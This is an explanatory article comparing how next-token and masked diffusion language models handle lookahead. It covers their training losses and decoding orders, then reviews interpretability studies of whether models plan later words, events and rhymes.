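# Implicit lookahead in next-token language models compared with any-order generation in diffusion language models

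## How do next-token and diffusion language models produce text?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A program uses those probabilities to choose tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Most chatbots use next-token models, which write one token at a time, strictly from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of empty output positions and fill them over several passes, not necessarily starting from the left.

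This difference matters for whether and how these models plan. For example, someone who wants to end a line of verse on a certain rhyme needs to think of the rhyme word before reaching the end of the line. A next-token model can't write that word down early, so any preparation for it has to happen in the network's internal activations while the model produces the earlier words. Lookahead here means any such computation about tokens the model has not yet produced. A diffusion model could in principle put the rhyme word in the last position first, then write the rest of the line to fit it.

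### Next-token models

A next-token model (also called autoregressive or causal) rests on the chain rule of probability. For a text x of L tokens:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_i | x_<i) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_L | x_1, …, x_L−1)

Here x_<i stands for all tokens before position i. The rule is exact for any text, and the network supplies each factor. Training runs the network over existing text and penalises it by −log p(x_i | x_<i) at every position, so the penalty is large when the network gives the actual token a low probability and near zero when it gives that token a probability close to 1. Generation computes the distribution for the next token, draws a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats, without changing any earlier token.

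The network is nearly always a transformer, a stack of layers that each compute one vector, called a hidden state, per position. Attention lets one position take in information from others. In a next-token model, attention is causal, meaning that position i draws only on positions 1 to i. Later text therefore cannot change an earlier hidden state, so the program can compute each position once and store what later positions need in a key-value (KV) cache. Every new position attends to this cache at every layer, so position 20 can use something the network worked out at position 3 even if it does not show in token 4. A next-token model has to use this cache to carry any lookahead from one position to later ones.

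### Masked diffusion models

The commonest kind of diffusion language model learns by restoring text with holes in it. The best-known open example is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe in full. For each training text they draw a number t at random between 0 and 1, then replace each token, independently and with probability t, by a mask symbol. At t = 0.1 the text is nearly whole, and at t = 0.9 it is nearly all holes. The network predicts every masked token at once, and the loss is a weighted cross-entropy over the masked positions only:

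Loss = −E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(x_i | partly masked text) ], with the sum over masked positions i

The factor 1/t compensates for the number of masked tokens. A text masked at t = 0.9 contributes about nine times as many terms to the sum as one masked at t = 0.1, so heavily masked texts would dominate without the weight. Older masked language models such as BERT trained with a fixed share of tokens masked. Varying the share from none to all lets the network generate text from a fully masked sequence, and with the 1/t weighting, the loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text. Attention in LLaDA runs in both directions, so every position can use information from every other.

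The canvas is the full row of output positions, filled and unfilled. Generation goes like this:

1. Put the prompt in front of a canvas on which every position holds the mask symbol.
2. Run the network once. It returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every unfilled position.
3. Pick a tentative token for each of those positions.
4. Keep some of the tentative tokens and put the mask symbol back over the rest.
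5. Repeat from step 2 until no position is unfilled.

Keeping a token in step 4 is called committing it, and in standard masked diffusion, committed tokens don't change. The decoding order is the order in which positions receive their tokens, which can differ from the order of the words in the text.

Only the canvas carries over from one pass to the next. LLaDA discards its hidden states and tentative tokens after each pass. A next-token model accumulates internal state as it writes, but plain masked diffusion must recompute anything it needs that it hasn't committed to the canvas.

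The choice in step 4 should in theory be random, but in practice developers use confidence-based decoding, which first commits the positions where the prediction is most certain. *From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measures of certainty as the probability of the top token, the gap between the top two, or low entropy, which means that the probability is concentrated on few tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nie and colleagues' base model scored 52.3% with random choice and 64.7% with confidence-based choice.

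### One sentence, two procedures

Suppose the prompt asks which country has Lima as its capital, and the answer is the six-token sentence "Lima is the capital of Peru". The table shows both models producing this answer one token per pass, with □ marking an unfilled position. The right-hand order is invented as an example. Evidence on how far real decoding orders depart from left to right comes later.

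| After pass | Next-token model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lima | □ □ □ □ □ Peru |
| 2 | Lima is | Lima □ □ □ □ Peru |
| 3 | Lima is the | Lima □ □ capital □ Peru |
| 4 | Lima is the capital | Lima □ □ capital of Peru |
| 5 | Lima is the capital of | Lima is □ capital of Peru |
| 6 | Lima is the capital of Peru | Lima is the capital of Peru |

In the left column, any trace of "Peru" before pass 6 exists only in hidden states. In the right column, the word is on the canvas after the first pass, so the five remaining predictions can all attend to it. But the network had to place it at position 6 in that first pass, even though "Lima is Peru's capital", which names the country earlier, would have been just as good an answer.

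A diffusion model can also commit several tokens per pass, which makes it fast. But the program draws tokens committed in the same pass independently of each other. For example, given the prompt "name a South American capital and its country", the network might give Lima and Quito even odds at position 1, and Peru and Ecuador even odds at position 6. If the program fills both positions in the same pass, half of the resulting sentences will pair a capital with the wrong country. If it fills them in separate passes, the second prediction depends on the first token.

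### Why masked training is training in every order

The chain rule does not care about left and right. The right-hand column of the table corresponds to a perfectly good factorisation of the same sentence: p(x_6) · p(x_1 | x_6) · p(x_4 | x_1, x_6), and so on. Any of the 6! = 720 orders would do. An any-order autoregressive model is a single network that learns the factors for all of them, and its loss is the ordinary next-token penalty averaged over random orders π:

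Loss = E_π [ Σ −log p(x_π(k) | x_π(<k)) ]

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that this loss and the masked diffusion loss are equivalent. If the six positions are revealed in a random order and we stop halfway, three tokens are visible and three are hidden. Each of the 20 possible ways of hiding three tokens is equally likely, and each hidden token is equally likely to come next. The any-order task at that point is therefore to predict a random hidden token from a random visible set, which is also the task in masked training. The weights match too. Averaged over all values of t, the factor 1/t gives the canvases with l masked positions a total weight of exactly 1/l per masked token, which is the chance that this token comes next in a random order.

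Left-to-right generation is the case where step 4 always commits the leftmost unfilled position. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several unmasking rules, alongside confidence-based ones. For training, *Set Diffusion* (2026) relates the next-token and diffusion losses under arbitrary distributions over generation orders, and a distribution that puts all its weight on left-to-right order gives the next-token loss.

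A six-token sentence yields 192 prediction tasks of the form "this hidden token, given that visible set". A next-token model learns only the 6 in which the visible set is everything before the hidden token. To generate in any order, a masked diffusion model has to learn all 192 with one set of weights, and only a small part of its training uses the inputs that left-to-right writing needs, in which the beginning is visible and everything after it is masked.

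Decoding order matters even when the losses are equivalent. With perfect predictions, every order would generate the same distribution of texts. Learned predictions are approximate and not quite consistent with each other, so the same trained network gives a different distribution over texts for each unmasking rule, as Turok and colleagues point out. Claims about what "the model" writes therefore apply to the network combined with a particular unmasking rule.

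### Blocks

Most diffusion models use block-wise decoding, also called semi-autoregressive decoding. The program divides the canvas into blocks of adjacent positions and fills the blocks from left to right, so the order can vary only within the current block. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats block size, the number of positions in a block, as a setting that controls how freely the model can choose the order. At block size 1, the model writes strictly left to right.

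LLaDA's results show why developers adopted block-by-block generation. After training on instructions and answers, the model scored 72.0% on GSM8K when it chose at random which tokens to commit, but only 12.9% when it chose by confidence across all 512 positions. Choosing by confidence within blocks of 32 raised the score to 73.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute the 12.9% score to their training data, in which end-of-text tokens pad the short answers. These tokens are very easy to predict, so when the model could choose any position by confidence, it committed far too many of them, filling the end of its answer before writing the rest.

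The block size also varies by task. For their reported results, Nie and colleagues used blocks of 8 positions on GSM8K, blocks of 32 on the programming test HumanEval, and a single block of 256 on the MATH problems. Any report of how far ahead LLaDA jumps needs to include the block size, because it limits that distance.

LLaDA trains on whole texts and uses blocks only when generating. Block diffusion also uses them in training, where the network learns to fill one block given the finished text before it. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of today's large diffusion models use blocks, commonly of 4 to 32 tokens. In its experiments, a masked diffusion model over the full sequence needed 12.8 times the training compute of a next-token model to reach the same likelihood. Block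 diffusion, which allows less freedom of order, needed 9.6 times at block size 32, 5.9 times at 8 and 4.1 times at 4. The models had at most 2.1 billion parameters, so the exact multiples may not carry over to larger ones, but the count of prediction tasks would also suggest that smaller blocks need less compute.

Once a block is final, the program can store its keys and values, as it would for a next-token model, and later blocks attend to them. Also like a next-token model, a block diffusion model can't yet write a word that belongs three blocks ahead, because the positions for that block don't exist yet.

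### The main open models

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream has 7 billion parameters. According to Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) in *Diffusion Language Models*, its developers started with the weights of a finished next-token model and trained it on a further 580 billion tokens. Comparing the two is useful because a left-to-right habit in Dream might come from that earlier model, whereas in LLaDA it has to come from the data or the decoding rule. LLaDA2.0 scaled masked diffusion to 100 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues note that developers have so far used the flexible interface of such models mainly to decode faster, by committing tokens in parallel.

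Uniform-state diffusion corrupts text by swapping tokens for random ones from the vocabulary instead of a mask symbol, and the network learns to recover the original. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* says the aim is to avoid the rigidity of masking, where a word is final as soon as it replaces a mask. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the leading open example, a model of 25.2 billion parameters made from the next-token model Gemma 4. It starts from a block of 256 random tokens, called a canvas. On each pass, the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, accepts new tokens from the most certain downwards until an entropy budget runs out, and fills all other positions with fresh random tokens. A token accepted on one pass can be replaced on the next if the surrounding text has made it unlikely. The program finalises all 256 positions after about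 12 passes on average, then begins the next canvas.

Along with the tokens, DiffusionGemma feeds a summary of its previous predictions at every position into the next pass, a technique called self-conditioning. Gao notes in *DiffusionGemma Explained* that the network can infer which tokens are random filler by comparing the earlier prediction with the token now on the canvas. Self-conditioning matters for the study of lookahead because it lets a tentative prediction about a later word carry over to the next pass without appearing on the canvas, which is not possible in LLaDA.

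### Tools for looking inside

Claims about lookahead rest on a handful of methods for examining hidden states. The Lima sentence will serve for all of them.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states without changing the model. For a hidden state h, it computes the label scores W·h + b and picks the label with the highest score. One could train a probe on the hidden states at the word "capital" in many sentences of this pattern to name the country at the end. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain the country in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

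In **activation patching**, a researcher runs the model on the Lima prompt and on a matching prompt about Quito, then copies the hidden state at one position and layer from the Quito run into the Lima run and lets the computation continue. If the answer switches from Peru to Ecuador, that hidden state carried information the answer depended on.

**Steering** adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding the vector doesn't require a second run of the model. A common choice for v is the difference between the average hidden states of two kinds of text.

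A single hidden state h mixes many pieces of information in the same numbers. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network, trained separately, that tries to isolate them. It rebuilds h as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from the many thousands it has learned. The sum never matches h exactly. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, so a label such as "South American countries" is an interpretation.

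A **transcoder** uses the same kind of features to imitate one layer's feed-forward part, the component that processes each position separately. It takes that part's input and reproduces its output, so the features show what the layer does to its input as well as what a state contains.

A researcher can replace a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and then draw an **attribution graph** for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the output token, and its edges show how much each node contributed to the next. A graph might run from "Lima" through a feature for Peru to the output "Peru". Because the graph describes the replacement network, it is a hypothesis about the original model until someone intervenes on the same features there.

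These methods support two different kinds of claim. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from a hidden state, even if the model doesn't use it. It is causally used if altering it inside the model changes the model's output. A probe alone can only show that information is decodable, and even that takes care. The model has already read "Lima" when it reaches "capital", so a probe that predicts "Peru" there may have learned only which capitals go with which countries. To be convincing evidence of lookahead, a probe has to outperform a simple predictor that uses only the visible words.

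Interventions can also be hard to interpret. A strong steering vector can push a hidden state far outside its normal range and change the output for reasons that have little to do with the information being studied, so careful experiments also try random vectors of the same size. If an intervention has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy that the researcher did not change.

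On every pass, a masked diffusion model outputs a distribution for each unfilled position, so anyone can read its prediction for position 6 without training a probe. Finding out whether that prediction affects what goes into position 2 still requires an intervention.

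## Why would a next-token model carry information about later words, and how far ahead does it reach?

In a next-token model, the loss at position 3 measures only the prediction of the next token. But position 5 attends to what the network computed at position 3, so changing that computation can lower the loss at position 5. Training makes such changes whenever they help, so the model can learn to prepare for later words.

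### How a later loss changes earlier computation

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the part of the training signal that rewards preparation from the part that doesn't. A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position. Suppose for a moment that each position i had its own copy, θ_i. The loss at position j would then depend on copies 1 to j, because position j attends to everything before it:

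ℓ(θ_1, …, θ_n) = Σ_j ℓ_j(θ_1, …, θ_j)

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Now make all the copies equal to θ again. The gradient for the shared weights is the sum, over every copy, of its effect on every loss it can reach:

∇_θ ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

For a text of three tokens, the sum has six terms:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
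|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | ∇_(θ_1) ℓ_1 | ∇_(θ_1) ℓ_2 | ∇_(θ_1) ℓ_3 |
| Computation at position 2 | 0 | ∇_(θ_2) ℓ_2 | ∇_(θ_2) ℓ_3 |
| Computation at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇_(θ_3) ℓ_3 |

The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction. The three terms above the diagonal change the computation at one position to improve the prediction at a later one. They are the only part of ordinary training that directly rewards preparing for later predictions.

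### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Hidden states could still help with later tokens if those terms had no effect. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes a feature at position i because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful further on, so later positions can use them from the cache even though training did not select them for that purpose.

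In the sentence "Lima is the capital of Peru", the network has to predict "is" at "Lima". Recognising that Lima is a city here helps, since the next word could otherwise be "beans". If the network uses that same feature at "of" to predict "Peru", the feature was a breadcrumb. The network is pre-caching if it also looks up the country at "Lima" because this lowers the loss on "Peru", five tokens later, even though it doesn't help predict "is".

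A probe can't distinguish the two, so Wu and colleagues changed the training. In myopic training, they delete the off-diagonal terms. Each position still attends to earlier hidden states, but training treats those states as constants and sends no gradient back into the computation that produced them. The resulting model can use information in earlier states, but it isn't trained to store information there for later positions. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a model with no incentive to pre-cache, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which real networks don't have.

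They first tried it on an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. At each of 64 positions the network receives a random number x_n and a coin flip z_n, and has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

When the coin lands tails (z_n = 0), the model only has to repeat x_n. When it lands heads, the model needs the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs. A two-layer network can do this by computing sin(10x_n) at position n, although it doesn't need that value there, and adding up ten stored values later. Computing all ten sines at the position where the sum is needed is far harder for a network that small.

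The ordinary networks learned to store the sines. A linear probe found sin(10x_n) in the first layer's output at position n, and the probe can't have computed it from the input, because the linear correlation between x and sin(10x) is practically zero. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26. The ordinary networks stored the sines even when heads came up only 1% of the time, a rate at which about nine in ten stored sines are never needed (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

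The result was different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million web passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that took its past hidden states from the ordinary GPT-2 and worked only on the next token. It reached 3.26, so ordinary GPT-2 loses very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain nearly everything. The small remainder looks like pre-caching, since the myopic model was better than the ordinary one near the start of a text and worse further on, where it would have lacked the stored features.

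The gap grew with size in the Pythia models that Wu and colleagues tested, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their 10 million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so they started every model from one that had already been trained in the ordinary way. Some of the growth may therefore come from larger models having more to unlearn. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long, so the test could not detect preparation that helps only over longer spans, such as a page. Within these limits, the results suggest that next-token training can produce real preparation, that small models need little of it for prose, and that larger ones probably rely on it more.

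### The predictability objection

Most later work trains probes on the hidden states of trained models to predict something later in the text. High accuracy does not by itself show planning, because text is predictable. If a story opens with two brothers fighting over a farm, a reader can guess that the relationship between them will change. A probe can learn to make the same inference from any hidden state that summarises the opening, even if the model has computed nothing in preparation for later text.

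Nobody can answer this by showing that hidden states contain more information about the future than the text does, because they can't. The network computes a hidden state h from the preceding text x by a fixed rule, and no such computation can add information. For any later feature y,

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore treats the question as one of how the model has organised the information in its input and whether it uses it. If a probe beats a predictor that sees only the text, the network has probably done some of the work of predicting y already. How much this proves depends on how good the rival is, since a large enough predictor could recompute the hidden states for itself.

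### The next few tokens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, made an early attempt to read later tokens from a single hidden state. They tried to recover the next four tokens that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, would output. Besides using linear probes, they trained ten vectors to serve as a prompt, ran GPT-J on them, replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one under study, and let the model continue. For the token after next, the result matched GPT-J's original output about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram table, which predicts each token from the one before it.

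The 48% figure overstates how much the hidden state encodes about later tokens. Pal and colleagues drew their test cases from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was more predictable than usual. The transplanted run also received the true intermediate tokens before predicting a later one. For example, if the state came from "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the run then received "New", GPT-J's remaining layers could predict "York" even if the state didn't encode it. The linear probes didn't receive the intermediate tokens, and at a middle layer they mostly scored between 20% and 30%, not far above the bigram table.

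Accuracy also rose with predictability, from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. However, later tokens were easiest to recover from the middle layers and the immediate next token from the last layer, which suggests something more than next-token prediction.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measured how quickly this information fades in ordinary text. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. They then trained linear probes to predict the token k positions ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At 8 tokens ahead, it was no better at any layer of the three models than a unigram baseline, which ignores the context and always guesses the most common tokens.

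A unigram baseline is about the weakest there is, so failing to beat it is informative. The probes had only 1,000 training passages to learn to choose among the whole vocabulary, and more data might have extended the limit somewhat. But the same kind of probe, trained on as few examples, did far better on rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, it could often predict the word that would end the second, on average 8 tokens away.

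This advantage of the line break over the first word of the new line grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Ma and Rui point out that the hidden state at the line break may have picked up the first line's rhyme word through attention, without later computation using it. They tested this by intervention, and the results differed greatly between models. The probes alone show that reach depends on the text, because a couplet fixes the sound of a word 8 tokens away and ordinary prose rarely fixes anything that far ahead so exactly.

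### Paragraphs and whole responses

A model might have settled the subject of its next paragraph without having settled any of the words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for such general properties before the first token of the response. They recorded hidden states from the prompt in eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained small neural networks on them as probes. The targets were:

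- the length of the response, and the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
- which of four animals would turn up in a story, and which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning;
- whether the model's answer would be right, and whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

Every probe did better than random guessing. For instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another set for the same task, though less accurately. Within a model family, probes did better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. For the story animal and for answer correctness, accuracy was high at the start of the response, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end.

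Random guessing is a poor baseline here because some prompts make the response easy to predict. One of the multiple-choice questions says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and "populated areas" is among the options. A probe could predict the model's answer because the question makes it obvious. Similarly, longer mathematical problems tend to need more steps. The probes transferred between datasets, which shows that they hadn't just learned the quirks of one collection, but a rule like "long problems take more steps" would transfer too. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences the response. Their results show that much about a response can be decoded from the prompt's hidden states, but without a baseline that predicts from the prompt's text alone, they don't show how much of this the model had prepared.

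In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break and tried to reconstruct the paragraph that followed. One method inserted the states into a copy of the model that had not seen the earlier text and had it generate text. The other trained a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate program, SONAR, could turn into text. For comparison, they gave the copy the first few tokens of the real paragraph instead. The table shows how similar each reconstruction was to the original paragraph, measured by cosine similarity between text embeddings.

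| What the writer had to go on | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, inserted into a blank model | 0.43 |
| First 5 tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

So the hidden states at the break were about as informative as five tokens of the next paragraph. They mostly encoded its subject. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be in at least the right general area, but only 3% shared details with supporting facts. The same approach did worse on an outline of the entire response, decoded from the end of the prompt. These results don't resolve the predictability objection, because the five-token baseline had no access to the earlier text, which is often enough to guess what the next paragraph will be about.

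In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about the next topic appears in a model's hidden states. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, then inserted hidden states from successive tokens into a blank copy of the model. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the text the copy generated had a similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. By this measure, the hidden states carried little about the second topic until the break. The method could miss information in a form that the blank copy doesn't pick up, but the sharp rise is hard to reconcile with a detailed plan held throughout the first paragraph.

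### Answers that take work to find

Another way to avoid the predictability objection is to probe for an answer that nobody can guess from the text without working it out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks, including several of this kind, to models that wrote out their reasoning. In Parity, the model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The prompt fully determines the answer, but a superficial reading gives no hint of it.

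Xu and colleagues probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to get more decisive reasoning. They used a small adapter to predict the final answer from a hidden state. On Parity, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, or chance, while the model counted through the list, then rose above 90% at the last digit. On Cycle, which asks whether two points in a network belong to the same loop, the probe could decode the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. These late jumps show that the probe could detect the answer once it was present, so its earlier failure is fairly good evidence that the model had not yet computed it.

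The models also scored near chance on both tasks when they had to answer without written reasoning. Their short horizon here is probably due to the limit on how much they can compute in one pass through the network, since a model can't hold an answer in advance if it can't yet calculate it.

Easier tasks looked more like those of Dong and colleagues, in that the first tokens of the reasoning already carried a rough signal about the answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching, but a system built on such signals still let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on up to 16.2% of questions, with a drop of 0.03 in overall accuracy.

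Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also find that the horizon depends on the task, by a method that avoids trained predictors of future text. They worry that a probe's score mixes what the model represents with what the probe has learned to work out. So they compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, count how often each code before the output occurs together with each code from later in the text, and calculate the mutual information between the two:

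I(Z_A; Z_B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

In an artificial grammar where only nearby symbols matter, the model's states before the output shared information mainly with the next token. When the task required looking further ahead, as in finding a path through a graph, the states also shared information with later tokens. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them look slightly further ahead.

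The measure does not need a probe, but it is still affected by how predictable the text is. Two stretches of a coherent text share information anyway, and in a path-finding problem the prompt already fixes much of what comes later. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare the values only within one setting and do not treat them as a direct measure of planning.

They also report that hidden states keep information about correct continuations that the model does not go on to write. This would be a more interesting kind of lookahead, since planning usually involves weighing alternatives, but Sion's experiments show how hard it is to establish. He tested whether hidden states recorded before a model's choice in small symbolic worlds contained information about the path it did not take. In a preregistered test on 293 pairs of worlds, his probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020, compared with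 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the choice.

A follow-up then showed that when there are few candidates, a probe that can identify the chosen one can find the unchosen one by elimination. Sion ruled this out by using pairs of worlds in which the continuing unchosen path differed but the candidates' internal vectors were bit-for-bit identical. Accuracy was 52.1%, indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.18). He concludes only that his method found no such representations, not that models lack them. Without these precautions, a positive result could easily have come from elimination.

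### Events in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test against the generated text itself. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. Human annotators accepted 91.9% of the events in a sample of 30 stories.

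At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. The baselines were probes of the same kind trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise only the text written so far. One baseline used a single embedding of the whole story to that point, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts. Scores are average precision, so a predictor that ignores its input would score the label's base rate.

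| Model | Gain over base rate, next event | Events ahead with a significant gain over base rate | Gain over the better text predictor, next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.229 | 1–5 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.213 | 1–7 and 9 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.282 | 1–9 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.190 | 1–4 and 6 | 0.081 |

The hidden states of all four models seem to carry information about at least the next four events when compared with the base rate. But they predict significantly better than both text embeddings only for the next event. The apparent longer reach is therefore what we would expect if the story so far makes some kinds of event more likely than others and the hidden states reflect that.

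Hidden states still predict the next event better under the best control in this literature, but that doesn't prove there is a separate planning process. Training shapes hidden states to predict what comes immediately afterwards, and the next event often begins soon after. A stronger text predictor might also narrow the gap. In three of the four models, embeddings of only the recent text did better than either of the main baselines, though still worse than the hidden states.

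Jung and colleagues then steered the models by adding a direction at every token of a new story. Their probe for the next event had learned this direction for changes between characters. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength they tried, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. The direction can therefore affect the mix of events, but because they steered throughout the story, we can't tell whether the hidden state at the end of one event normally determines the next. Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models, but at high strengths, either adding or subtracting the direction reduced the share of these events and badly damaged the writing.

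## Do next-token models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Rhyming couplets are a cleaner test of lookahead than stories. The first line fixes the sound of the second line's last word, which usually comes several words later. A researcher can therefore change a hidden state at the end of the first line and check whether the last word of the second line changes.

A model might improvise its rhyme, writing most of the line without regard to it and choosing a rhyming word only when the line is about to end. Or it might plan, choosing an ending first and then writing towards it. Both methods can produce good verse, so a reader can't tell from the finished couplet which one the model used.

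### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, chooses a rhyme before writing the line. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic notes in its summary for general readers that the second line had to both rhyme and make sense.

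Lindsey and colleagues traced where "rabbit" came from by drawing attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. Each feature reads the input to one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The graphs led back to the newline between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and neither was in the prompt.

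Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on these features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model ended the line with other rhyming words, such as "habit", much more often. The middle of the line also changed. For example, "His hunger was a powerful habit" drops the comparison with a starving animal because it would no longer fit. When they suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", found in a different poem, the model ended the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

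They also repeated the suppression and injection at each position in the prompt, one at a time. Only the intervention at the newline affected the final word. This is the study's strongest evidence for planning, because the newline comes several words before the rhyme and the effect has to persist through all of them.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some of them or because the model doesn't always plan. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers have inserted, not how often it makes one of its own.

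Neither Haiku's weights nor the transcoder is public, so outsiders can't check any of this directly. Several groups have instead looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### Steering towards another rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) replaced the transcoder with simple steering, which let them test 23 Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". To switch a couplet from one family to another, they steered with 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average hidden states.

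They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model then wrote the second line, and they counted how often that line ended with a word from the new rhyme family.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models ended their lines in the new rhyme family about as often as they normally rhymed. By itself, this is weak evidence of planning. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so changing its hidden state from an "-ick" word to an "-ain" word is much like editing the prompt. An improvising model would follow the edit too, since it would attend to that word when generating the rhyme.

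Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words leading up to the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the same model complete them without the first line. For example, the model might still complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", even though its input no longer includes the previous line, which ended in "brick". In all 23 models, the replacement word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. When the models had been steered toward a different rhyme family while writing the lines, the replacement word belonged to that family at a similar rate. So the models choose words that make the rhyme more likely, and an intervention at the end of the first line changes that choice.

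In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues could see roughly when this happens. After the "brick" line, the model's own continuation ended with "every trick". Steered towards "-ain", it kept the opening "And stood for years, enduring" and ended with "sun and rain". The two versions differ only in their last few words. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, accounted for most of the effect. The researchers copied only those heads' outputs from the steered run into the normal run, and in four couplets this reproduced 59% to 93% of the change in preference between the two endings. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they contribute much to the prediction at only a few positions, usually late in the line.

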